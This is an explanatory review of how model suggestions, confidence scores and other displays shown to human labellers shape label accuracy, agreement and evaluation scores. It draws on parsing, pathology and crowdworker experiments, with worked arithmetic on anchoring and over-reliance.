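# How What Human Labellers Are Shown Affects the Quality of Their Feedback

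## What labellers are shown and how its effect is measured

Data labelling means attaching human judgements to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them or researchers can test a model against them. A labeller might mark the subject of a sentence, name the animal in a photograph, score a chatbot's answer from one to five, or pick the better of two answers. (Many studies call labellers "annotators" or "raters".) Labellers often see more than the item itself, such as a model's proposed answer, the model's confidence as a percentage, a paragraph of reasoning, search results or a few sample images. Designers add these things to make labels cheaper or better. Whether they succeed depends heavily on how often the model is right and on what the experimenters count as better.

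Developers use human judgements to train a model, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. Researchers also use them for evaluation, treating a set of labels as correct (the ground truth) and scoring a model by how often it agrees with them. The judgements may be category labels, ratings (a score for a single output) or preferences (a choice between outputs). A preference is a weaker claim than a label because, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives, and all of the answers shown may be wrong.

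Developers use people's preferences to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores any piece of text. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Labellers' mistakes therefore reach the chatbot through the reward model. AI models now supply some of the feedback too, but the proportion is not public. Lambert calls the labelling interface "more of an art than a science", because researchers have done little to find out how small changes in it affect what people do.

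### What a display can contain

The most direct addition is a suggestion, a label that a model proposes and the labeller sees before or while deciding. In pre-annotation, a model labels everything first and people correct its labels. A suggestion can also include several labels, as in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), where the interface shows the five most likely labels and offers the rest on request.

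Other displays give information about the answer or the item. A confidence score is a model's numerical estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Reasoning may explain the model's own answer or critique someone else's. Outside evidence is material such as search results or source documents, which the labeller can read without knowing what the model concluded. Example items show what a category typically looks like. Working systems combine these displays. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a platform that shows people retrieved reference notes and an analysis of what the searcher wanted while they judge answers to search queries. The designers wanted judgements to rest on information instead of intuition. But the analysis comes from the same model that wrote the answers, so a labeller who accepts it is judging those answers by the model's own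 reading of the query.

Labellers may also be shown pictures of the dataset or of how a model behaves on it, such as a map that places similar items close together or a chart of where the model makes errors. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces for collecting feedback. Three put outputs next to each other or in a list. Two draw a map or a tree of a simulated agent's behaviours, from which the labeller picks whole groups to compare. The sixth, DxHF, breaks two chatbot answers into separate claims and links the claims that match. DxHF adds no facts, but the labeller's view of the text still depends partly on a language model, which decides what counts as a claim and how relevant it is.

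Timing matters as well as content. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, showed annotators model outputs only after they had made their own first judgement, to keep that judgement independent. Most experiments use this order too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, people decided first, saw the advice and could then revise their decision, which let researchers observe each change of mind. Ordinary pre-annotation shows the model's answer from the start, and someone who has not yet formed a view has less to compare it with, so results from one arrangement may not apply to the other.

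### Judging an item and choosing which items to judge

Labelling a dataset involves deciding which items to label and then what label each one gets. Displays can help or harm either decision. In active learning, an algorithm picks the items whose labels should help the model most, while in visual interactive labelling, a person picks them from a picture of the dataset.

A confidence score shown beside an item may sway the labeller's judgement of it. The score can also decide whether a person sees the item at all. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), the dominant way of combining people with language models is to have the model label everything and send people only the items selected for review based on its confidence scores. No one then reviews the wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence.

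Poor judging produces wrong labels, but even correct labels are unhelpful if the labeller chose the wrong items, as when someone working from a map labels the tidy clusters and skips the sparse regions between them. Checking the labels against a ground truth will not reveal a poor choice of items. To detect that, researchers have to train a model on the labels and measure its performance.

### Anchoring, reliance and calibration

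Anchoring is the influence of a value or answer seen first on the judgement that follows. Researchers can measure it directly when the judgement is a number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, models the final assisted estimate as a weighted mix of the participant's own earlier estimate and the AI's. When the AI's value was closer to the truth than the participant's, it carried a weight of 0.74, against 0.26 for the participant's own. When it was further from the truth, its weight was 0.30, against 0.64 for the participant's own. Participants therefore relied more on the AI when its value was the more accurate one, but its less accurate values still shifted their estimates.

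Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, so that the labeller does worse than without it. Not every study checks whether the labeller did worse. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had made the same mistake unaided. Ten others looked for cases where the person abandoned a right first answer for the model's wrong one. Establishing harm requires a baseline, either the same person's earlier answer or the work of people who saw no display. The fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used the second. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), raises the extreme worry that a rater who gets the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer, which would remove the point of having a person there.

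Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which the labeller does not use a model's help when it is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures both failures using only cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people switched to, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that they did not switch to. Work on pre-annotation uses different names for the same failures. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) call overlooking a model's mistake undercorrection and changing a correct suggestion overcorrection.

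A labeller could avoid both if the model's confidence were a good guide. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. But a model that gives 70% confidence to every answer, and is right on 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated and offers no hint about which answers to check. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, therefore measured separately how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Their statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. It was 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini, so the confidence scores are some help to a labeller, but plenty of wrong answers will have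 high ones.

### Assisted accuracy

Any display that contains a model's answer allows the same accounting. Let m be the model's accuracy. Let a(right) be the labeller's accuracy, with the display on screen, on items the model gets right, and a(wrong) the labeller's accuracy on items the model gets wrong. Then:

Assisted accuracy = m × a(right) + (1 − m) × a(wrong)

Suppose a hypothetical labeller scores 75% unaided. With a model's suggestions, the labeller scores 95% when the model is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the model is right on 80% of items, assisted accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%, a gain of nine points. If the model is right on half of them, assisted accuracy is 67.5%, a loss of 7.5 points. Assisted and unaided accuracy are equal when 0.95m + 0.40(1 − m) = 0.75, where m is the share of items the model gets right. This gives m = 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64.

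| Model's accuracy (m) | Labeller alone | Model alone | Labeller with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 50% | 67.5% |
| 0.64 | 75% | 64% | about 75% |
| 0.80 | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| 0.90 | 75% | 90% | 89.5% |

At an accuracy of 0.90 the labeller still gains from the suggestions, but the model alone would do slightly better (the crossover is at m ≈ 0.89). An assisted score should therefore be compared with both the human alone and the model alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call beating the human alone augmentation and beating both synergy. They describe one experiment that used the same interface on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. On bird photographs, people alone scored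 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, which is synergy.

The hotel-review pattern is the usual one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from experiments with generative AI and found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of human or AI by 0.35 standard deviations. These experiments vary a great deal and cover far more than labelling. Still, it is easier for people with AI to outperform people alone than to outperform the better of the two, and a study that compares only "with AI" and "without AI" tests only the first.

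The formula has a weakness of its own, which is that the two a terms probably move when m does. People who catch a model in frequent errors may start to check it, and the errors that remain in a better model may be harder to spot. Nor is it safe to read the whole drop from 75% to 40% as damage, because items that defeat a model tend to be hard for people too. Shi, Christ and colleagues found as much with 416 raters and 3,957 items, on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. Taking the majority or most common answer of three raters, unaided people were right on 62.5% of all items but on only 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong. The damage is the fall from that lower figure:

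Change in accuracy = m × (gain where the model is right) − (1 − m) × (loss where it is wrong)

When the raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% where it was wrong. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, so the net effect is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or about −0.8 points, which matches the overall change from 62.5% to 61.7%. The overall change was small even though the display removed more than two-fifths of the cases in which people could have corrected the model. The comparison is observational, and it sorts items by Sonnet's benchmark answer, which was not always the advice a given rater saw, so it supports the pattern better than the exact sizes of the effects.

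The gap between a(right) and a(wrong) can be much larger than in the invented example. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. The system was simulated. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Without an unaided score on the same images, these figures give a(right) and a(wrong) but not the size of the harm.

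### What studies measure, and why the measures part ways

Accuracy is the most common outcome measure; 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report it. Measuring accuracy requires a ground truth, which is hard to establish for preferences, so experimenters usually have to take one from an existing source. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) counted a choice between two chatbot answers as correct when it matched the label in an existing preference dataset. By that standard, their claim-by-claim display raised the accuracy of 160 participants from 61.6% to 66.3%.

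It also added 18 seconds to the average comparison. Speed is the second concern of most labelling projects, and it often trades off against accuracy. With a fixed budget of hours, the slower display yields better labels but fewer of them. A suggestion can also save time because people have stopped checking it, which yields more labels but less accurate ones. How labellers feel is a poor guide to their speed. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites an experiment in which labels from a language model made annotators more confident but no faster.

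Agreement can mean agreement among labellers, which rises when they all copy the same mistake, or agreement with the model, which is a weak measure of quality. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and that people follow two-thirds of the time. With that same rate of agreement, people score 100% if they overrule the AI exactly where it is wrong, but 33.3% if they overrule it only where it is right.

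Some studies measure the label distribution, which is the share of items in each category. A model that favours one category can shift these shares even when each label is defensible. If a researcher wants to know how common something is, this shift makes the finding wrong, however accurate the individual labels are.

The last outcome is the performance of a model trained on the labels, which is the most expensive to measure and often the one that matters. It depends on which items people labelled, how many they labelled, and the pattern of their mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite earlier evidence that errors are more systematic under pre-annotation and more random when people work alone. Random errors partly cancel out over a large training set, but the new model learns a repeated error as if it were a rule, so two sets of labels with the same accuracy can produce models of different quality.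 If the labels are used to evaluate a model whose suggestions the labellers saw, some of that model's mistakes will have entered the ground truth, and its score will be too high.

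## Linguists and pathologists who see the machine's answer first

Linguists have built ground truth by correcting machine output since at least the early 1990s. For the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text marked up for grammar, a program tagged each word with its part of speech and people fixed the tags. The Treebank's makers compared this method with tagging by hand. *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) recounts that hand tagging took twice as long, produced twice as much disagreement between people and left about 50% more errors. Those figures gave little reason to tag by hand, and German, French and Arabic projects adopted the correction method. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the method was as safe as it seemed.

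### Correcting a parser

People who annotate grammar label each word with its part of speech, the word it depends on (its head) and the relation between the two. In "the dog chased a cat", "cat" depends on "chased" and is its object. A parser is a program that finds heads and relations, and its usual score is the share of words for which it gets both right.

Berzak and colleagues took 360 sentences (6,979 words) from essays by upper-intermediate learners of English. Their five labellers were MIT students with majors or minors in linguistics, who had trained for two months and then spent five months annotating essays of the same kind. For each sentence, the experimenters picked four of the five at random. One annotated the sentence from scratch, a second reviewed that annotation, a third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG.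 The last three did not know whether they were correcting a person or a program. To approve a word, they had to delete a mark beside it, which was intended to stop them from approving words without checking them.

The result was three versions of the ground truth for the same sentences. The experimenters scored both parsers against each version:

| Ground truth | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
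| Human annotation, reviewed | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The two parsers score the same against human-made labels. When the labels began as Turbo's output, Turbo's score rises by almost seven points and it leads RBG by 4.3. When they began as RBG's output, RBG leads by about 3.5 points. A developer choosing between the two would therefore pick whichever parser's output the labellers had corrected. Turbo appears to make 39% fewer errors against labels that began as its own output than against human-made ones, and RBG 32% fewer, although neither program changed.

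Let m be a model's true accuracy and c the share of its errors that reviewers catch. If the reviewers leave its right answers alone, its score against the corrected labels is 1 − c(1 − m). A model that is right 80% of the time, and whose reviewers catch half its errors, will score 90%. A rival model loses points, because its right answers count as wrong wherever the first model's mistakes survive. The same arithmetic applies to a language model scored against labels it suggested.

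A higher score does not by itself prove that the labels are worse, because the parser may have been right where the human annotator slipped and the reviewer missed it. So for each sentence, the fifth student, who had not worked on it, ranked the competing versions wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. These judges preferred the human-made head to the one from Turbo's corrected output in 64.0% of 444 disagreements, and the human-made relation in 61.5% of 439. For RBG the figures were 61.4% and 57.7%. If one answer was better in every disagreement, starting from Turbo's output produced the worse head in a net 124 cases (0.28 × 444), or 1.8% of all words. That loss of quality is real, but much smaller than the distortion in the parser's score.

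The quality comparison is also a little uneven. Two people worked on each human-made sentence and only one on each parser-based sentence, so part of the gap may come from the second person's review and not from anchoring. This may also be why the result contradicts the Penn Treebank's, where no second person reviewed the hand tagging. The objection doesn't apply to the reversal between Turbo and RBG, since one person corrected each sentence in both cases.

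Most of the damage came from mistakes that only one parser made. Where a reviewer had approved an answer that only Turbo gave, judges preferred the human-made version about 79% of the time for heads and 81% for relations. Where both parsers had given the approved answer, those figures were 58% and 52%. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the words on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch, though they did not test this. Agreement between parsers lowers the risk but does not remove it, since the 58% was still significantly above half.

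### Time saved and errors left behind

Projects correct machine output mainly to save time, which Berzak and colleagues did not measure. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) measured the time four annotators spent on a Czech translation of *Wall Street Journal* articles, divided into eight batches of 1,250 words. For each batch, two annotators corrected a parser's output and two worked from scratch, so nobody saw the same text twice. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. Without other aids, accuracy on heads was 96.5% with or without the parser. Accuracy on heads and relations together was 95.0% with the parser and 94.5% without it, a difference well within the noise.

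Their ground truth deserves some trust because the people who wrote the guidelines settled every disagreement among the four versions of each batch. Two of the four annotators had never seen the parser's output, so a parser error that both correctors missed would usually have shown up as a disagreement, though not if all four annotators made the same error.

Mikulová and colleagues also tried two aids that helped annotators check an answer without proposing one. One was a set of automatic checks that flagged combinations the guidelines forbid. The other showed a related annotation of the sentence's meaning, made earlier by people, beside the annotator's own work. Together they raised accuracy on heads and relations from 95.0% to 96.6% for people correcting the parser, and from 94.5% to 96.8% for people annotating from scratch. These aids improved the labels, while the parser's suggestions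 saved the time. The team estimated that using the parser and both aids would cut one pass over their two-million-word collection from 5,400 hours to 3,400.

Fort and Sagot tested how good the suggestions have to be by having two annotators correct part-of-speech tags from eight versions of one tagger, whose accuracy ran from 66.5% to 96.4%. With the best version, the time for ten sentences fell from about 7.5 minutes to 2.5 for one annotator and from 11.5 to 2.5 for the other. A version with 81.6% accuracy, trained on only 50 sentences, saved nearly as much time. Only the 66.5% version was significantly slower to correct. Their explanation is that reading takes the same time whatever the quality of the tags, while fixing takes time in proportion to the number of errors. Once errors are few enough, reading takes up most of the time and further improvements to the tagger save little more.

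They do matter for accuracy:

| | Alone | With the 81.6% tagger | Alone | With the 96.4% tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate annotator | 98.1% | 95.8% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Less accurate annotator | 94.6% | 95.2% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

Each pair of columns covers the same 25 sentences, which the annotators first tagged by hand and later tagged by correcting a tagger's output. The less accurate annotator improved with both taggers. The more accurate one lost 2.3 points with the weak tagger, or about 12 extra wrong words out of 523, despite having tagged those sentences before. Fort and Sagot thought these errors so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them, and both annotators reported concentrating harder without suggestions. The weak tagger did save time, so a project that measured only time would have judged it a success.

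Labellers do adjust to some extent. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff compared three ways of pre-annotating an Alsatian dialect and found that labellers adapted their correction effort to how good the suggestions seemed. The lapses of Fort and Sagot's better annotator suggest that this adjustment is unreliable.

The kind of error changes as well. Beck and colleagues cite this same experiment as evidence that pre-annotation leaves systematic errors and unaided work leaves random ones. Working alone, the more accurate annotator made scattered mistakes. With pre-annotation from the best tagger, four of that annotator's roughly nine mistakes were past participles labelled as adjectives, an error the tagger often made. Copying the tagger would produce this pattern, and the parser scores of Berzak and colleagues also suggest copying, on a much larger sample. Still, nine mistakes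 by one person are weak evidence for a general rule.

Unaided mistakes are not always random either. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators marked what a sentence reveals about its speaker. Their unaided labels were rarely wrong but often covered only about half the cases. A language model caught some of the omissions, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian. Because the annotators had labelled the sentences before seeing the model's output, the project could compare what they and the model had each missed.

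### Agreement between people who saw the same suggestion

Most labelling projects have no ground truth to check against, so they measure how often two labellers agree. Suggestions raise that figure. In the Penn Treebank's own trial, annotators agreed on 92.8% of tags when they worked from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a tagger's output. Mikulová and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For their annotators working without other aids, suggestions raised agreement on relations from 0.96 to 0.99 but barely changed accuracy.

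Seeing a model's suggestions can make labellers agree more often without making them more accurate. In a simple example, two labellers answer yes or no on 100 items. Alone, each is right on 90, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81 items (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on one, so they agree on 82. Now both see suggestions from a model that is right on 80 items. They accept all the right suggestions, and each independently catches half of the 20 wrong ones. They both catch five of the wrong suggestions and both miss another five, so with the 80 right ones they agree on 90 items. Each labeller is still right on 90.

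| | Accuracy of each | Agreement | Both wrong | Errors among agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 90% | 82% | 1 item | 1.2% |
| Each catches 50% of wrong suggestions | 90% | 90% | 5 items | 5.6% |
| Each catches 30% of wrong suggestions | 86% | 91.6% | 9.8 items | 10.7% |

In the last row, the labels are worse but agreement has risen again. Kappa also rises, from 0.64 to 0.80 and then to 0.83 if yes and no are equally common, because it corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement from copying the machine's answer. A project that keeps only the labels on which two people agree is worst off, because it keeps the errors they share. Beck and colleagues, whose own experiment had crowdworkers correct figures from company tables, warn that studies reporting good quality from pre-annotation often measured quality by agreement.

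To get a cleaner measure of agreement, Berzak and colleagues had two people annotate 300 *Wall Street Journal* sentences from scratch and gave each version its own reviewer, so that neither version depended on the other or on a program. Agreement was 95.65% on parts of speech and 90.33% on heads and relations. Part-of-speech taggers had by then scored over 97% on the same part of the Penn Treebank for more than a decade, which is higher than the agreement between trained people. The treebank's labels may still reflect the biases of the tagger that first produced them, or taggers trained on nearly a million words of the treebank may have learned conventions that the annotators had not. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

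### Quality control that allows for a shared bias

One response is to keep collecting judgements but stop treating them as independent. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a procedure that tracks two unknowns for each item: whether its current label is right, and whether the reviewers share a bias in its favour. In their example, a labeller prefers the longer of two chatbot answers, and two reviewers approve the choice. A standard procedure counts the approvals as two separate pieces of evidence, though all three people may simply like long answers.

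In the model, a reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong has strength w, and the shared bias pushes towards approval with strength d. The chance of approval is σ(w) for a right label with no bias and σ(d − w) for a wrong label with the bias active, where σ turns any number into a probability. If w = 1 and d = 2, both chances are σ(1), or 73%, so the two cases produce the same pattern of approvals, however many reviewers there are.

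Suppose that before any review the label has a 50% chance of being right and the bias a 25% chance of being active, and that in fact the label is wrong and the bias is active. A procedure that ignores bias will grow more and more certain that the label is right. One that tracks both unknowns will settle at

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 75%

and stay there. Further reviews of the same kind are then a waste of money, and the procedure can pay for a different kind of check, such as a fresh label or an arbitrator less exposed to the bias. In pre-annotation the natural choice would be someone who has not seen the suggestion.

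The method assumes that labels have only two values, that a bias stays either active or inactive through all the checks on an item, and that reviewers' remaining errors are independent once the bias is accounted for. Its most demanding requirement is that whoever runs the procedure must know which biases are possible, how likely each one is and how strongly it influences each kind of reviewer. For labellers who see suggestions, those numbers would have to come from an experiment like that of Berzak and colleagues, in which some labels are made without any suggestion. The method could therefore reduce the number of independent labels needed, but some would still be necessary.

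The evidence that Yang and colleagues' procedure works is modest and involves no human labellers. They had language models judge 40 factual claims, and gave the models that reviewed and relabelled the claims the same background account, which could be misleading. The procedure left no wrong labels, while a version that ignored bias left one. A simpler version that tracked the two unknowns separately also left none, at a 2.7% higher cost. With lower penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, the full procedure did 19% worse than the simpler version. On a set of health questions, it underestimated how reliable replacement labels were, estimating 72.7% when the observed figure was 80%, and left every item unresolved. Accepting cheap replacements would have been better.

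The problem it addresses does occur, at least among language models. Yang and colleagues looked at the deliberately misleading items in LLMBar, a test of how well models judge answers. Follow-up judgements supported the first choice about as often when it was wrong (68.5%) as when it was right (68.8%).

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

A labeller can only accept or change a suggested grammatical label, but can move a numerical estimate part of the way towards a suggestion. In the experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells among all the cells in a tissue image. Pathologists routinely make this estimate by eye because genetic tests need a sample with enough tumour DNA. Their estimates vary a lot, so a suggestion could help.

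Everyone first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same 20 again, this time with an AI's percentage, its cell detections and some example images on screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell detector, very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the others. With its help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points on untimed images and from 15.3 to 12.2 on timed ones.

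To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a regression to all 560 assisted estimates:

Assisted estimate = constant + b₁ × own earlier estimate + b₂ × AI's estimate + personal offset + error

The personal offset allows for people who always estimate high or low. Someone who repeated the earlier estimate and ignored the AI would have b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, and someone who copied the AI would have the reverse. The fitted weights were 0.55 for the person's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The researchers then fitted the model separately to cases where the AI had been closer to the truth than the person and cases where it had been further away:

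| | Constant | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI closer to the truth (297 cases) | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth (234 cases) | 2.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 60% and the AI estimates 40%. If the truth is 42%, the AI is closer, and the pathologist's predicted estimate with AI assistance is 0.76 + 0.26 × 60 + 0.74 × 40, or about 46%. The pathologist's error shrinks from 18 points to about 4. If the truth is 58%, the AI is further away, and the predicted estimate is 2.23 + 0.64 × 60 + 0.30 × 40, or about 53%. The error grows from 2 points to about 5. The pathologist gains much more accuracy in the first case than they lose in the second.

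Whether this is bias depends on what the pathologist could have known. Someone with two independent estimates of equal quality, and no way to tell which is better, should average them, giving each a weight of one half. The AI was closer in 297 of the 531 cases in the table (56%), so by that rough standard an overall weight of 0.44 on the AI is not excessive. Using good advice also means being pulled somewhat towards bad advice. The pathologists gave the AI less weight where it was further off, which suggests that they may have looked at the image again and trusted the AI less where it did not fit.

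A more basic difficulty is that the "own estimate" was two weeks old. If a pathologist covered up the AI's number and estimated again, the new estimate, the old one and the AI's would all track the true percentage, each with its own error. If the old estimate and the AI's were about equally accurate, and the true percentages differed between images by much more than those errors, the regression would give each a weight of about one half, even though the AI had no influence. Splitting the cases adds to the problem, because where the AI was closer, the old estimate was often unusually bad. A second look would then tend to land nearer the truth, and therefore nearer the AI, with or without its help. Both the anchoring and the discernment could partly be products of the method. The AI's weight did rise from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, but unaided estimates were also less accurate then,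 and a regression gives less weight to a noisier estimate.

Counting changed decisions shows the harm more directly. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, a person switched from the correct side to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29, a person switched from the wrong side to the correct one, also matching the AI. The AI's help reduced the average error, but among the decisions that switched to its side of the threshold, more became wrong than became right. The researchers reported a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560). That understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the 560 estimates include those where it was on the correct side.

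Average confidence also rose with the AI, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. People who were more confident while using it stayed closer to its number, and those with more experience relied on it less.

The pathologists probably used the AI sensibly most of the time and sometimes abandoned a correct answer because of it. How much it swayed them is uncertain, because nobody made a second estimate without the AI. Having half the participants do so would show how much estimates change without the AI's influence. A stricter test would add a random positive or negative amount to the AI's number before showing it. That amount contains no information about the tissue, so any change in the estimates that tracked it would be anchoring.

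## Correcting AI suggestions where there is a right answer

Five linguistics students or 28 pathologists are too few to compare many versions of an interface, so researchers use crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for a small fee. Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Experts had already established the right answers, so the researchers could count every mistake.

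### Ten tables and eight conditions

On each of ten screens, the labeller saw a table and a number that an AI had supposedly read from it, such as a company's 2020 emissions in one of three categories. The labeller marked the number correct or incorrect, and the rules for deciding were printed below.

In fact the researchers wrote the suggestions by hand. They imitated mistakes that language models had made on such tables in an earlier project: a number from the wrong year or the wrong category, a number with a digit wrong, or a number that broke the rules. Staging the suggestions let them decide exactly where the errors fell. They varied three things, each in two versions, and assigned labellers at random to one of the eight combinations:

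- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Labellers who rejected a suggestion either had to enter the right value or did not.
- Labellers either could or could not win a bonus of £0.75, which went to the most accurate 10%. Everyone earned £1.95 for the task.

The first three screens were part of the treatment, so only the other seven counted towards the results. Everyone saw the same seven, in random order, with three correct suggestions and four wrong ones. Beck and colleagues used these measures:

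Undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

Overcorrection = correct suggestions rejected / all correct suggestions

Accuracy = (correct suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions rejected) / all suggestions

On these seven screens, a labeller who accepted every AI suggestion would have an accuracy of 3/7 (43%) and an undercorrection rate of 100%, while one who rejected every suggestion would have an accuracy of 4/7 (57%). The labellers' average accuracy was about 67%.

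None of these measures covers the value a labeller enters to replace a rejected one. A labeller who spots an error and replaces it with another wrong number gets full credit. The experiment therefore measures how well people detect errors, but not how well they fix them.

### The cost of making a correction

Beck and colleagues expected people to reject fewer suggestions when a rejection meant extra work. Survey respondents behave similarly, and start answering "no" once they notice that a "yes" brings follow-up questions. Crowdworkers who had to supply the right value did make fewer corrections, and they accepted more wrong figures. Their accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68% against 66% for the others, because they also rejected fewer correct figures.

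Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation containing an earlier version of the study, gives the full regression, from which one can work out the size of each effect. The percentages below are for the regression's baseline labeller (an Asian American woman under 35, sceptical of AI and among the fastest quarter of workers), averaged over the other two treatments:

| | Overcorrection | Undercorrection | Accuracy |
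|---|---|---|---|
| No correction required | 38.6% | 30.5% | 66.0% |
| Correction required | 31.2% | 35.2% | 66.5% |

The two effects nearly cancel, and the change in accuracy is not significant in the regression. The net effect depends on how often the suggestions are right. If m is the share of correct suggestions, requiring a correction changes accuracy by 7.4m − 4.7(1 − m) points. This is zero at m = 0.39, close to the actual share of 0.43 on the screens that counted. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same two effects would raise accuracy by about six points, although more of the model's errors would go uncorrected than without the requirement.

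That forecast depends too heavily on one table to be reliable. The suggested figure for the company BlackBerry was correct, but recognising this took knowledge of two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of labellers accepted it. If this was one of the three correct suggestions used to calculate the overcorrection rate, it alone contributes 26 percentage points (79% divided by three) to a rate of between 31% and 39%. Labellers who had to enter a replacement may have looked for one in the table, found nothing better and accepted the suggested figure. Requiring a replacement might help much less with ordinary figures, which few people wrongly reject.

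The rise in undercorrection is a better guide to practice, since any project that asks for a replacement value makes rejecting a suggestion more work than accepting it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag wrong suggestions and another supply the right values, so that flagging takes the same effort as approving. They did not test this arrangement, which would need a second person for every flagged item.

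### Early errors and bonuses

People who began with three wrong suggestions treated the next seven much like people who began with three correct ones. In Beck and colleagues' regression, among labellers with no bonus and no required correction, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the first three suggestions on accuracy runs from about −2 to +3 points, so any effect was probably small. This is surprising because an earlier experiment they cite found that people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

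One possible reason is that nobody told the labellers which suggestions had been wrong, so a person who missed the early errors would not have formed a bad impression of the AI. Another is that more than half of the later suggestions were wrong for everyone, so a labeller who began with three correct ones soon saw a mistake. The mammography experiment that used a simulated AI built up trust with ten correct suggestions, not three. There may also have been a brief effect on the fourth or fifth screen, but the researchers could not check because the software did not record the order in which each person saw the tables.

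The bonus made no consistent difference either, but it was a weak test of money as a motive. A labeller with average prospects had a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75. That chance was worth 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the fee for roughly nine minutes' work. The bonus also did not offset the temptation to avoid typing. In Beck's regression, requiring a correction reduced the number of corrections more among people who could win the bonus than among those who could not, though Beck and colleagues found no meaningful effect of such combinations of conditions in their later analysis.

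Many of the mistakes may have been ones that no bonus could prevent, because paying labellers to look harder does not teach them emissions accounting. Labellers caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules. If the BlackBerry figure and one such error were both among the seven suggestions that counted, those two screens accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the mistakes.

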